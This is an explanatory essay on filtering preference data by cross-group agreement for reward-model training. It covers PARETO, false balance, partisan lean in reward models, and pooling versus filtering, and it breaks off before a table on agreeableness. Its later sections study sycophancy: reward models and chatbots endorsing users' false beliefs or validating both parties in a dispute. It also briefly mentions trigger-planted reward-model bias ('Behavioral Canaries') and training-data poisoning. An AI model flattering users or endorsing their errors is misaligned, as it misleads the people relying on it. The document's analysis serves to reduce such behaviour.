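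Some of the differences between formats also seem to be systematic. People gave higher ratings to answers with more information, but put more weight on accuracy when they compared two answers. PARETO is therefore good evidence that opposed groups can approve of the same answer, but much weaker evidence of how often they would choose it over another. Showing the same participants two of the existing answers side by side would supply most of the missing evidence at modest cost.

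### Agreement is not truth

An answer can please both sides and still be wrong. PARETO can't show how often this happens, because the researchers avoided purely factual disputes. For example, they asked whether corporations should pay a carbon tax, not whether the climate is changing.

Stray and colleagues offer a reason to expect approval to favour accuracy. People will withhold approval from an answer that presents their own side's case badly or misleads readers in favour of the other side, so errors should lower an answer's chance of maximum equal approval. They call this a hypothesis for future work, and Stray made it conditional on the participants valuing accuracy.

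The argument is reasonable for errors that help one side, because the other side has a motive to catch them, but it doesn't work for errors both sides share. If 70% of each group believes the same myth about nutrition, an answer repeating the myth will get a high bridging score and pass the filter, and the reward model will learn to favour it.

Even partisan errors cause trouble for a filter. If 90% of one group but only 35% of the other prefer an accurate answer about vaccine safety, the filter discards the comparison. The reward model then learns neither the false claim nor the correction from it.

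A developer could have someone check the facts first, then use bridging only to choose between answers with no known errors. Stray and colleagues would reply that facts and values are hard to separate in real controversies, since people also disagree about which sources to trust. That is true of many political questions, but it is no reason to use bridging scores to judge whether a statistic is invented or a date is wrong.

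Participants' comments also suggest that approval has little to do with evidence. Among people who liked a default answer, 24% mentioned its accuracy and 10% mentioned its evidence. For balanced answers, the figures were 13% and 3%. A language model sorted these comments, and people don't mention everything they notice. But the balanced answers probably had little room for evidence, because they had to fit two arguments into 150 words.

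### Vague and falsely balanced answers

Ovadya and Thorburn worry that cross-group approval favours shallow content, which is especially relevant because the winning format in PARETO was a short summary of two positions. One participant rejected the balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

Among people who strongly disliked a balanced answer, 10% complained of false balance and 20% of poor clarity, compared with 6% and 10% for default answers. These percentages make the balanced answers look worse than they were, because far fewer people disliked them.

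| | Balanced answers | Default answers |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who strongly disliked the answer | 4% | 7% |
| Of those, complained of false balance | 10% | 6% |
| Complaints of false balance as a share of all readers | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Of those, complained of poor clarity | 20% | 10% |
| Complaints of poor clarity as a share of all readers | 0.8% | 0.7% |

The most common complaints about balanced answers were that they oversimplified the issue and that they were one-sided, each at 45%. The second complaint is odd because the answers gave both sides equal space, but it fits the hostile media effect, a well-replicated finding that people with strong views see even-handed coverage as biased against them.

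Few readers objected to the balanced format, but a reader can approve of a neat summary without learning anything from it.

Vague statements may also win support from both sides because each side can read its own meaning into them. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues tested this on policy proposals in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026). They measured a proposal's ambiguity by how much raters disagree about what it would permit in specific cases. If a share *x* of raters thinks the proposal permits a case, the disagreement is 4*x*(1 − *x*), which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. The proposal's ambiguity score is the average over all the cases. To make this practical, language models wrote the cases and served as the raters.

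The researchers looked at four public consultations on Polis, one about ride-hailing apps in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. For each proposal, they calculated the lowest-share score across the opinion groups. More ambiguous proposals did no better on this measure. Dong and colleagues also examined statements that an AI system had drafted to help small groups in the UK find common ground. As the statements became more ambiguous, fewer people strongly agreed and more were neutral or agreed slightly, while the share who disagreed barely changed. Ambiguity seems to have weakened supporters' enthusiasm without winning over opponents.

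This is useful but not strong evidence against the suspicion. The researchers checked their simulated raters against people on only 20 university speech policies, where the rank correlation was a moderate 0.48. They didn't adjust for other differences between statements, such as length. An answer can also be bland without being ambiguous, as with "People disagree about gun control for many reasons", which is clear but almost useless.

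A developer can reduce the risk by including a specific, informative balanced answer among the candidates, so that raters on both sides can reject an empty one in its favour. If all the candidates are empty, the filter can only favour one empty answer over another.

### People outside the chosen groups

A filter with two groups treats agreement between them as agreement among everyone. PARETO divides people only by their position on each issue. The score for each type of answer on an issue is based on about 186 ratings, so a group that made up 2% of participants would supply about four. If transgender participants objected to an answer about transgender athletes that both sides liked, their ratings would hardly change its score.

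*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that the measurement depends on who proposes the viewpoints and who judges whether they are defensible. In PARETO, the researchers proposed the viewpoints themselves, writing two positions for each issue.

Equal approval protects some minorities. If 20% of the population takes one side of an issue, their approval counts as much as that of the other 80%. But this helps a minority only if the developer counts it as one of the sides. Stray thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five groups when testing an answer, and would include positions that many people hold or that have consequences for many people.

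Stray and colleagues suggest a more exact rule, called proportionally representative clustering. If a developer selects *k* positions to represent *n* people, the rule guarantees representation to any group of at least *n*/*k* people with similar enough views. With five positions, a group must make up at least 20% of the population to have this guarantee. Extending it to a group of 2% would take 50 positions, which is too many for a reliable lowest-share score.

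Under this rule, a position qualifies if enough people hold it, even if it is repugnant or false. Stray and colleagues defend this by arguing that excluding a large faction from democratic debate may lead it to attack democracy itself, but they make an exception for cases such as incitement to imminent violence. Stray also recognizes that someone could try to make a position look more popular than it is, for example by planting text in a model's training data.

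A deeper criticism, which Stray and colleagues take from the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, is that treating unequal parties equally preserves the inequality between them. They reply that equal approval already gives a smaller side more than its proportional weight, that favouring the weaker side would drive the other side away from a shared source of information, and that people often disagree about which side is weaker. These replies are fair for a minority that forms one of the sides, but they don't help people the issue affects if the developer never counted them as a group. A separate review of the comparisons that pass would probably help those people more than another adjustment to the bridging score.

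### Equal approval and the limits of neutrality

Stray argues for equal approval because he thinks the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of people who disagree, much as a mediator must keep the trust of both parties. He bases the equality on the dignity of the people who hold the opinions, not on the opinions having equal merit. He also doesn't want a system that leaves everyone's views unchanged, because it would have to hide good arguments.

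Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no answer can be fully neutral, because a moderate answer is a political position and saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. They add that even the ideal of neutrality favours particular values, such as tolerance and civility. They conclude that developers can only approximate neutrality, and describe eight ways of doing so. Some, such as refusing to reply or labelling a reply as biased, apply to a single answer. Others apply to a whole system or to the range of AI systems available to people.

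PARETO's balanced answer is an example of what Fisher and colleagues call *reasonable pluralism*, which presents all reasonable viewpoints. They rate this approach well for usefulness, fairness and user choice but poorly for safety and clarity, and warn that it can make a weak position look as credible as a strong one. PARETO's results give some support to their concern about clarity. Among people who liked an answer, 72% praised the clarity of balanced answers, compared with 82% for default answers.

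The two positions are closer than they first appear, since Stray accepts that AI systems can't be free of values. Maximum equal approval is best understood as one possible approximation, and a survey can measure it. But whoever runs the survey still has to choose the sides, and decide whether raters should judge fairness or approval and whether a side with 10% support should count as much as one with 90%. The result also depends on public opinion. An answer about government healthcare that has maximum equal approval in the US might look heavily tilted in a country where few people oppose the policy.

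Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief based on Fisher and colleagues' paper, calls for research into which approximations of neutrality users value. PARETO partly answers that question, but it didn't include deliberate refusals. Stray and colleagues point out that a refusal may have no political slant and still win little approval. If so, a comparison between a refusal and a balanced answer would easily pass a bridging filter, and the reward model would learn to score refusals lower. A developer who wants a chatbot to stay out of certain political subjects would need to exempt those comparisons from the filter.

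## Whether the reward model would be less polarized

Few of the comparisons that pass a bridging filter are between an argument for one side and an argument for the other. Supporters could say that this is what the filter is for, since a reward model can't learn to favor a side from comparisons that aren't in its training data.

### What the filter takes out

Suppose raters judge answers partly on qualities that everyone values, such as clarity, and partly on which side an answer takes. Write *s* for the shared part of the preference for answer A over answer B, and *d* for the part that divides the groups. On the log-odds scale of the Bradley-Terry model, members of group 1 prefer A by *s* + *d*, and members of group 2 prefer it by *s* − *d*. If *d* is larger than *s* in size, the groups prefer different answers and the comparison is contested. With 60% of the raters in group 1, pooled training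 gives A a reward gap of roughly

$$0.6(s + d) + 0.4(s - d) = s + 0.2d$$

The 0.2*d* term is the advantage group 1 gets from being larger. The filter removes the comparisons in which *d* outweighs *s*, so the answer with the better shared qualities wins every remaining comparison. If the developer records only the winner, and neither side's answers are better written, the labels no longer favour group 1.

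Training on the individual votes restores some of the larger group's advantage. Suppose two comparisons both pass a threshold of 0.6. In the first, 80% of group 1 and 60% of group 2 prefer a left-leaning answer. In the second, 60% of group 1 and 80% of group 2 prefer a right-leaning one. The support is symmetric, but group 1 casts 60% of the votes, so the left-leaning winner gets 72% of the total and the right-leaning winner gets 68%. The reward gaps are 0.94 and 0.75, so the model learns a slightly stronger preference for the left-leaning answer. Giving each group equal weight makes both gaps 0.85. A developer who trains on votes would therefore need to weight the groups equally as well as apply the filter.

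### Scores without political data

The argument for the filter assumes that a reward model with no political training signal treats both sides alike. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) ran a closely relevant experiment in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, measuring *partisan lean*, the average difference in reward between matched left-leaning and right-leaning statements. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 13,855 pairs of statements, instructing it to keep each pair similar in style and length.

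The researchers trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, starting from three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. The four training datasets covered science questions, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and simple everyday facts. The researchers found very little political content in the data (about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others) and removed it before training. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the left-leaning statements still got higher rewards on average. The lean usually grew with the size of the model.

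Wording could have caused this. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more negations, for example, a model could learn to score negations lower and so give right-leaning statements lower scores. To check, Fulay and colleagues trained a simple model that uses only short runs of words. It had a similar lean on the everyday facts, which a language model had written, but not on the other three datasets. The reward models' lean also varied by topic. When the general and topic-specific terms in the regression are added together, left-leaning statements scored 0.23 points higher than right-leaning ones on labour unions but 0.15 points lower on the death penalty.

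The 12 results aren't independent, because they share one family of small models and one set of statements. Truthfulness data is also an imperfect substitute for the output of a bridging filter. If the left-leaning statements on climate change agree better with the scientific evidence, a model that has learned to reward truth may favour them for that reason. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that removing political content doesn't by itself produce equal scores.

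Reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also lean politically. Fulay and colleagues tested three public ones, and all three favoured the left-leaning statements. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, examined whose opinions seven public reward models match. She had each model score the possible answers to 493 survey questions, turned the scores into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how well they matched people overall, but the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was similar across models. The average rank correlation between models was 0.67 across all groups and 0.83 among the party groups. Describing a group in the prompt didn't steer the models towards its opinions.

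In Elle's study, the reward models best matched Americans from the South with less formal education. This is hard to reconcile with a left lean, especially since two of the reward models appear in both studies. The method may explain some of the conflict. A model whose scores barely distinguish the answers produces nearly even percentages, which resemble those of any group whose members disagree with one another. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten would not change which answers score highest, but it could change which group the model seems to match. Matched statements test more directly which side a reward model favours. Elle's result is more useful as a sign that different reward models share some of the same tilt.

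Reward models also seldom score two answers as equal when people do. In *Diverging Preferences*, when most raters had called a comparison a tie, models trained on majority labels gave the answer they scored higher a 66–67% chance of winning. Training on every rater's label lowered this to 58–63%. Because the figure is always for the higher-scored answer, it can't fall below 50%, and small random differences push it up. Most of the disagreements in that study also concerned style or unclear prompts, not politics. Still, a developer shouldn't expect a reward model to score answers on a subject equally merely because its training data show no clear preference.

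### Where the lean comes from

Fulay and colleagues did not establish where the lean comes from. It may come from the *base model*, the language model that a developer retrains to output scores. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma, families of open language models from Meta and Google. They asked questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, and had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. Models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma did so for words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

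These reward models came from different developers with different data, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They used the same comparisons and settings for both families and changed only the base model. The difference between the families was widest at the start of training. With about 77,000 comparisons, it narrowed for the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. The researchers also found the same difference in the probabilities that the original language models assigned to the words before any preference training.

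In their experiments, the reward models built on Llama and Gemma became similar only after roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Those built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. In the earlier example, the bridging filter left only 2,000 comparisons from a budget of 100,000 judgments. A reward model trained on so few would probably keep more of its base model's values than one trained on the whole budget without a filter.

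The study measured achievement and relationships, though, and mostly through one-word answers. It doesn't show that a partisan lean is equally hard to train away. For that, base models would first have to lean politically, and the evidence on this is mixed:

- *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compares the training documents of three open model families with the models' stances on eight policy issues. The political skew of the documents correlates strongly with the stances of most of the base models.
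- *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) reports that base models mostly recommend left-leaning policies for the US, but that conversational models usually lean further left.
- Fulay and colleagues cite earlier survey-based work by Santurkar and colleagues, in which base models were further right and moved left after fine-tuning.

In both the second and third findings, later training moves models leftwards, though the starting point differs. So the base model is unlikely to be the only source.

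Another source is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a language model to imitate example answers before using any comparisons. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' stances on 550 questions about divisive topics during training. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model on real chatbot conversations, the share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points. When they used a synthetic set of instructions instead, the neutral share barely changed and the supportive share rose by 15 points.

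Preference training usually changed the stances less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets expressing almost the same values, so that the choice between them carries little information about politics. But reinforcement learning with a reward model raised the share of supportive answers by 5 points on abortion, 11 on immigration and 20 on climate change. The dataset's preferences came from GPT-4, so these shifts aren't evidence about human rater groups. The results do suggest that ordinary preference data contain few explicit political choices for a filter to remove, and that a model can still drift on political topics.

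*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) offers similar evidence. Fine-tuning changed language models' scores on that test, a questionnaire that places people on a political map, but whether the fine-tuning data were political made no particular difference. The study covers few models, and their scores also changed with the wording of the prompt. If reward models behave similarly, removing political comparisons would leave much of their political lean.

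### How far partisan feedback spreads

A filter will also miss some contested comparisons, and those could affect how the reward model scores responses on other subjects. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of such spillover. It examines what would happen if Democrats and Republicans used different chatbots and each chatbot learned from its own users. In a companion experiment with 1,884 Americans, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and less likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid for accurate answers.

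To test the effect on the models, Törnberg and colleagues made two copies of the same language model. They had the model write eight candidate answers to each of 500 multiple-choice survey questions on which the parties differ most. For every question, 50 simulated users preferred the answer most popular in their own party to the least popular one. One copy learned from a 90% Democratic audience and the other from a 90% Republican audience. Both learned through DPO, so the experiment had no separate reward model.

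The researchers then tested the copies on 160 new questions with large gaps between the parties. Over five runs per model, the two copies gave different answers to an average of 40.9% of the questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. In all 15 runs, the Democratic-trained copy chose answers that were relatively more popular with Democrats. Chance wouldn't explain that consistent direction, but it may explain some of the raw difference, because the researchers didn't train any pair of copies on the same audience to measure how much they would differ anyway.

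A stricter test used questions from an area of politics, such as foreign policy or economic policy, that had been left out of training. The Qwen copies still differed on 39.8% of questions with one prompt format and 33.7% with another, and the average difference was always in the expected direction. The other two families were less consistent. Mistral showed a stable partisan difference mainly on economic and welfare questions, while the direction of the difference for GPT-OSS changed with the subject and the prompt.

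That test shows that a model can carry a partisan pattern from one issue to another. It doesn't show a bridging filter failing, because all the remaining training data was partisan. But the carry-over matters for a filter because contested comparisons that pass by chance mostly favour the larger group, so a few on immigration could also affect the scores on gun control. The effect would probably be small. When Törnberg and colleagues used the same 90–10 audiences but trained more gently, the copies differed on only 3.1% of unseen questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral.

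Real pools of raters are seldom as lopsided as 90–10. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used only survey questions on which the majorities of two groups gave different answers, and varied one group's share of the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They repeated the experiment with groups defined by party, education and religion. On questions the training covered, the larger group's opinions made up an even bigger share of the models' answers than of the data. On other questions, the models also moved towards the larger group, though less, and mostly between 30% and 70%.

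That range includes many ordinary rater pools. In Community Alignment, left-leaning Americans outnumber right-leaning ones by about two to one. Rater imbalance therefore seems worth correcting. A filter that removed contested comparisons would remove most of the signal that Liu and colleagues' models exaggerated. They also found that the exaggeration mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, although the answers still followed the mixture in the data.

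### Whether the lean reaches the chatbot

A partisan lean in a reward model matters because it can pass to the chatbot. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tested this with gender bias in *From Constitutions to Control*. They altered preference labels so that the preferred job recommendations more often followed gender stereotypes, then trained reward models on those labels. Each reward model picked the best of several answers, and the researchers fine-tuned language models on its picks. With standard reward models, more bias in the labels produced more stereotyped recommendations. The bias also spread to film recommendations, which the training didn't include.

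The same researchers built a reward from separate scores for many kinds of behaviour, including arguing for liberal positions and arguing for conservative ones. When they raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones, all three of their language models moved to the right, even on topics left out of training. Because the experiment explicitly rewarded political argument, it shows that a politically slanted reward moves chatbots in its direction, but not how strongly an ordinary reward model would move them.

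A reward model's bias can shrink a good deal when it is used to train a chatbot. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) describes reward models that learned to favour a certain kind of response when a document contained a trigger. The extra reward for that response was 0.48 on one dataset and 0.53 on another, but after reinforcement learning the chatbots' own bias was only about 0.08 and 0.12, or about 17–23% of the reward model's. The fraction may differ for political bias, and it should depend on how strongly the developer penalizes moving away from the original model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which works out in theory how a systematic shift in raters' judgments would pass through training, says that nobody has yet measured the size of the effect in real systems.

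A neutral reward model wouldn't necessarily produce a neutral chatbot either, because equal rewards leave the language model's original odds unchanged. If the language model starts out four times as likely to argue for one side as for the other, the reward would have to favour the side it argues for less often to make the odds even.

The results with DPO fit this reasoning. Liu and colleagues first gave language models a partisan preference and then trained them again on a balanced mixture of Democratic and Republican answers. With DPO, the models stayed close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of answers from the other party to lose their preference. DPO measures reward relative to the starting model, so evenly split choices train the model to keep its existing odds. Another round of supervised fine-tuning worked much better, removing the preference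 from every starting point when each party supplied between 40% and 60% of the answers.

Training can also make a chatbot's answers balanced without removing what it has learned about partisanship. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), Tam compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta trained it to follow instructions and human preferences. She gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences, many of them about politics. The earlier version often completed these by advocating for the left or the right, while the later version described several perspectives. But the later version's internal activity still contained a direction that separated Democratic from Republican text, and Tam's previous work had shown that amplifying it could bring partisan answers back.

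Tam also argues that some of the left lean in earlier studies may come from multiple-choice tests, which don't let a model give a balanced answer. This criticism applies to Törnberg and colleagues and to Liu and colleagues, since both used survey questions with fixed options. A model that picks the Democratic option when it has to choose might still describe both sides fairly in conversation. Llama's later version shows that a developer can train a model to do this. A bridging filter could do the same only if the comparisons it kept rewarded two-sided answers over one-sided ones. Based on PARETO's averages, no such pair would pass the filter.

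### Filtering or pooling

Pooling discards no comparisons, so a filter should do better than pooling to justify the comparisons it discards. Törnberg and colleagues tested whether pooling would stop their two copies from diverging. They used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with 20 simulated users per question, and replaced a growing share of each copy's audience with users drawn from the whole survey population.

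| Share of users from the whole population | Unseen questions with different answers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

The partisan difference between the copies also fell, from 0.057 to 0.009 on a scale based on the parties' survey answers. The researchers ran each condition only once, so the exact figures could easily change, but the fall is large and steady.

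It is also to be expected, because with full pooling both copies learn from the same population. The remaining 3.8% may be little more than chance. The test shows that pooling makes two models similar, but not that either is neutral. Both could lean towards the majority, as in the 60–40 example. Törnberg and colleagues recognize this, writing that pooling only moves the question to whose preferences should define the shared target.

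A bridging filter could plausibly make the two copies similar as well. Within each party, the simulated users all rank the answers by the same popularity figures, so if a filter kept only the pairs of answers that both parties rank in the same order, the 90% Democratic audience and the 90% Republican one would produce the same labels. The copies would then have fewer questions to learn from. The researchers didn't test such a filter. It would be more useful to compare the partisan lean of one filtered model with that of one pooled model.

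Ordinary pooling is also a weak baseline on this measure, because a developer can instead pool the data and give each group equal total weight. If all 60 raters in group 1 prefer A and all 40 in group 2 prefer B, equal weights reduce the reward gap from 0.41 to zero. Training then pushes the model to score the two answers equally, whereas a filter removes the comparison and leaves the model to extrapolate their scores from other data.

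Like a filter, equal weighting requires the developer to know each rater's group, but it doesn't need several raters per comparison. The same budget could therefore cover 100,000 comparisons instead of 2,000, and Christian and colleagues saw the base model's influence shrink at about 100,000.

The filter does have the advantage of not favoring the more united group. Suppose 90% of group 1 prefers A and 60% of group 2 prefers B. With equal weights, A gets 65% support and a reward gap of 0.62, because group 1 is more united. The filter would discard this comparison. A developer who wants to respect strong preferences may be happy for the united group to win, but one who wants a model that doesn't take sides should prefer the filter or train the reward model to give both answers equal rewards.

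Neither method can fix flaws in the candidate answers. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, training hardly shifted a model's values when the candidate answers were too similar, and counting the votes differently wouldn't change that. A political lean in the candidates might even spread through comparisons unrelated to politics. Liu and colleagues found that small models that learned ordinary tasks from a larger model with a partisan preference picked up that preference, although the training data contained no explicit opinion questions. Those models imitated the larger model's answers, though, and a reward model that only compares answers may pick up less.

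The table sets out what each method could do about the different sources of lean.

| Source of lean | Bridging filter | Pooling with equal weight for each group |
|---|---|---|
| More raters from one group | Removes most of it; the rest requires equal weights or a single label per comparison | Removes it |
| One group is more united | Removes the contested comparisons where this matters | Leaves it |
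| Base model | Leaves it, and less data may make it stronger | May reduce it if there is enough data |
| Earlier supervised fine-tuning | Leaves it | May reduce it, but less reliably than new fine-tuning |
| Candidate answers | Leaves it | Leaves it |

If a developer's main problem is an unbalanced pool of raters, equal weighting looks like the better first step, because it corrects the imbalance directly and keeps all the data. A filter is more attractive when one group is much more united than the other and the developer can afford many raters per comparison. With either method, the developer would still need to measure the reward model's partisan lean on matched statements, since the model's scores could be skewed even if the raters were balanced.

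## Whether the reward model would be less sycophantic

A sycophantic reward model favours whichever side the user is on, whereas a partisan one favours the same side whoever is asking. The sycophantic model might give a high score to praise of rent control when a supporter asks about the policy, and to criticism of it when an opponent asks. Averaged over both users, its scores could show no partisan lean, so a developer can't assume that a filter that reduces polarization also reduces sycophancy.

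### Two reasons to prefer an agreeable answer

Raters who share the user's opinion may choose the answer that agrees with the user because it also agrees with them. Which raters have this reason depends on the user's opinion. For example, supporters of rent control have it when the user supports the policy, and opponents have it when the user opposes it. Raters may also choose the agreeing answer because they like supportive, reassuring answers, whatever they think of the opinion, and this preference can be equally strong in every group.

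If group 1 holds the user's opinion and group 2 rejects it, the log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer are *a* + *b* in group 1 and *a* − *b* in group 2, where *a* is the pressure common to both groups and *b* is the pressure from raters' own opinions. The table applies the 0.6 threshold to two comparisons, treating the shares as exact.

| User wants confirmation that | *a* | *b* | Group 1 choosing agreement | Group 2 choosing agreement | Filter |
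|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent control works | 0.8 | 1.5 | 91% | 33% | drop |
| A weak business plan is sound | 0.8 | 0.3 | 75% | 62% | keep |

The shared taste for agreement is the same in both rows, and it survives in the comparison that reaches the reward model.

Raters also value accuracy, so *a* is the shared taste for validation minus the shared taste for correct answers. If the plan has an obvious flaw, *a* could easily be negative. With *a* at −0.8 and *b* at 0.3, 62% of group 1 and 75% of group 2 would choose the critical answer, and the filter would keep a comparison that favours candour. Community Notes raters seem to reward accuracy like this. Whether the filter helps with AI answers therefore depends on the sign of *a* in the comparisons it keeps.

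Raters' own opinions may also contribute less to sycophancy than they first appear to. When a user on group 2's side asks for confirmation, *b* pulls group 1 away from the agreeing answer and group 2 towards it. If both sides supply equal numbers of users and raters, these pulls cancel on the log-odds scale. For the pulls to produce a habit of agreeing with users, raters must tend to share the opinions of the users whose conversations they judge.

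### How a taste for agreement grows during training

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training against a reward makes a chatbot agree more often with users who are wrong. They consider prompts that express a false belief, and sort the possible answers by whether they endorse the belief. Suppose the language model starts out endorsing it with probability *p*, and let β again be the weight of the penalty for changing the model (their paper uses β for the inverse). The best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where *r* is its reward, and rescales the results to sum to one.

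Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the endorsing answers, and $m_0$ the average over the rest. The new probability of endorsing the belief is $p\,m_1$ divided by $p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0$. Subtracting the original *p* gives

$$\text{change in endorsement} = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Endorsement therefore becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. If a model endorses a false belief 20% of the time, and every endorsing answer earns 0.8 more reward than every correcting one, training raises the rate to 36% when β is 1 and to 55% when β is 0.5. If a model never endorses the belief, *p* is 0 and training can't raise it.

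Because the exponential gives extra weight to high rewards, a few persuasive endorsing answers with very high scores can raise the rate of endorsement even if correcting answers score better on average. When the penalty is strong, the average rewards determine whether the rate rises or falls. Choosing the highest-scoring of several drafts similarly favours endorsement if endorsing answers are overrepresented among the top scores.

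Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in rewards to the raters. Raters reveal which kind of answer they prefer only in a *mixed pair*, which contains one endorsing answer and one correcting answer. For each mixed pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that a rater prefers the endorsing answer, then average these over the pairs the original model would produce to get *B*. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' preferences perfectly, endorsing answers get higher rewards on average exactly when *B* is positive. If the fit is imperfect, *B* must exceed a margin that grows with the error for the result to hold.

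*B* can be negative even if raters usually prefer answers that endorse the user's view. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the endorsing answer in each of nine mixed pairs, but only 2% do in a tenth pair, where the endorsement is absurd. The log-odds are 0.41 for each of the nine and −3.89 for the tenth, which makes *B* about −0.02. A few comparisons in which raters overwhelmingly reject a flattering falsehood can therefore outweigh many in which they mildly prefer the endorsing answer.

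To test how often reward models favour endorsing a user's error, Shapira and colleagues added a user's wrong guess, or a challenge to a correct answer, to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts, so the reward models favoured correction on most prompts, at least for questions with a known answer. Picking the highest-scoring answer made endorsement more common where endorsing answers scored higher on average and less common on the other prompts, as the theory predicts.

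### What a filter does to the condition for amplification

A bridging filter doesn't alter anyone's vote, so it changes *B* only by changing which mixed pairs count. Suppose the two groups are the same size and the user's claim is wrong in both rows of the earlier table. Combined support for the agreeing answer is 62% on rent control and 69% on the business plan, which gives log-odds of 0.49 and 0.78. Without the filter, *B* is their average, 0.64. The filter keeps only the business plan, which raises *B* to 0.78.

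This would make the reward model slightly more sycophantic. If it applied the same bonus for agreement to every prompt, and the chatbot started out endorsing 20% of false beliefs, training with β at 1 would raise the rate to 32% without the filter and 35% with it. These numbers are only illustrative. The rate is higher with the filter because, as in the earlier example of cautious and bold answers, removing contested comparisons can leave a clearer signal, whether it favours flattery or correction.

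If no mixed pair on a subject survives the filter, the reward model has to extrapolate from other subjects. It could then learn from politically harmless praise that users like agreement, and apply that lesson to claims about vaccines.

The correction that Shapira and colleagues propose acts on the shared taste directly. It subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. For a single prompt, the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing endorsement is

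$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the example where every endorsing answer earns 0.8 more than every correcting one, λ is 0.8. The penalty returns endorsement to its original 20%, not to zero. Of all the ways to prevent an increase, it changes the fully trained chatbot least. Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all false-belief prompts, because a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new ones.

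They haven't trained a chatbot with this exact correction, but they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy. To apply the penalty, a developer needs to detect endorsement reliably, including endorsement through selective framing, and to know that the user is wrong. That is feasible for questions with checkable answers and much harder for a user's account of a quarrel. The penalty doesn't depend on rater groups, so a developer could use it with or without a bridging filter.

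### What people reward in existing preference data

The sign of *a* has to be determined from data. Several studies have tested existing comparisons for a preference for agreement, but none separates raters into opposing groups, so they measure the combined effect of both pressures.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided the best-known early evidence that preference data rewards sycophancy. The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. They then fitted a model to predict people's choices from these features, and it was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed the probability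 of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2025) examined requests for personal advice, where there is often no fact to get wrong. Its test, ELEPHANT, detects answers that protect the user's self-image. The researchers applied it to 1,404 requests from three preference datasets, with about two thirds of the requests coming from PRISM. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language than the rejected ones, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing of the problem or avoided suggesting concrete action. People seem to have rewarded a gentle manner rather than uncritical advice, though a model trained on these choices might not distinguish between the two.

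A later version of the paper, *ELEPHANT*, shows why this kind of sycophancy might escape a political filter. The researchers gave 11 chatbots each party's account of the same moral conflict. In 48% of cases, the chatbots told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they were not in the wrong. A chatbot that had learned one group's moral views would presumably have sided with the same person each time. This pattern looks more like the result of a preference for validation shared across groups, although the test measures chatbots' behaviour and can't show which part of their training caused it.

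Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, qualify these findings by asking whether agreement was appropriate, since an answer that confirms a correct claim isn't sycophantic. They used a language model to judge each claim users made and rate each answer on a seven-step scale, from strong challenge to explicit validation. The study covered HH-RLHF, Community Alignment, and Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. In the table, the agreeableness gap is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable. The final column is the same calculation for answers that agreed when they should have pushed back.

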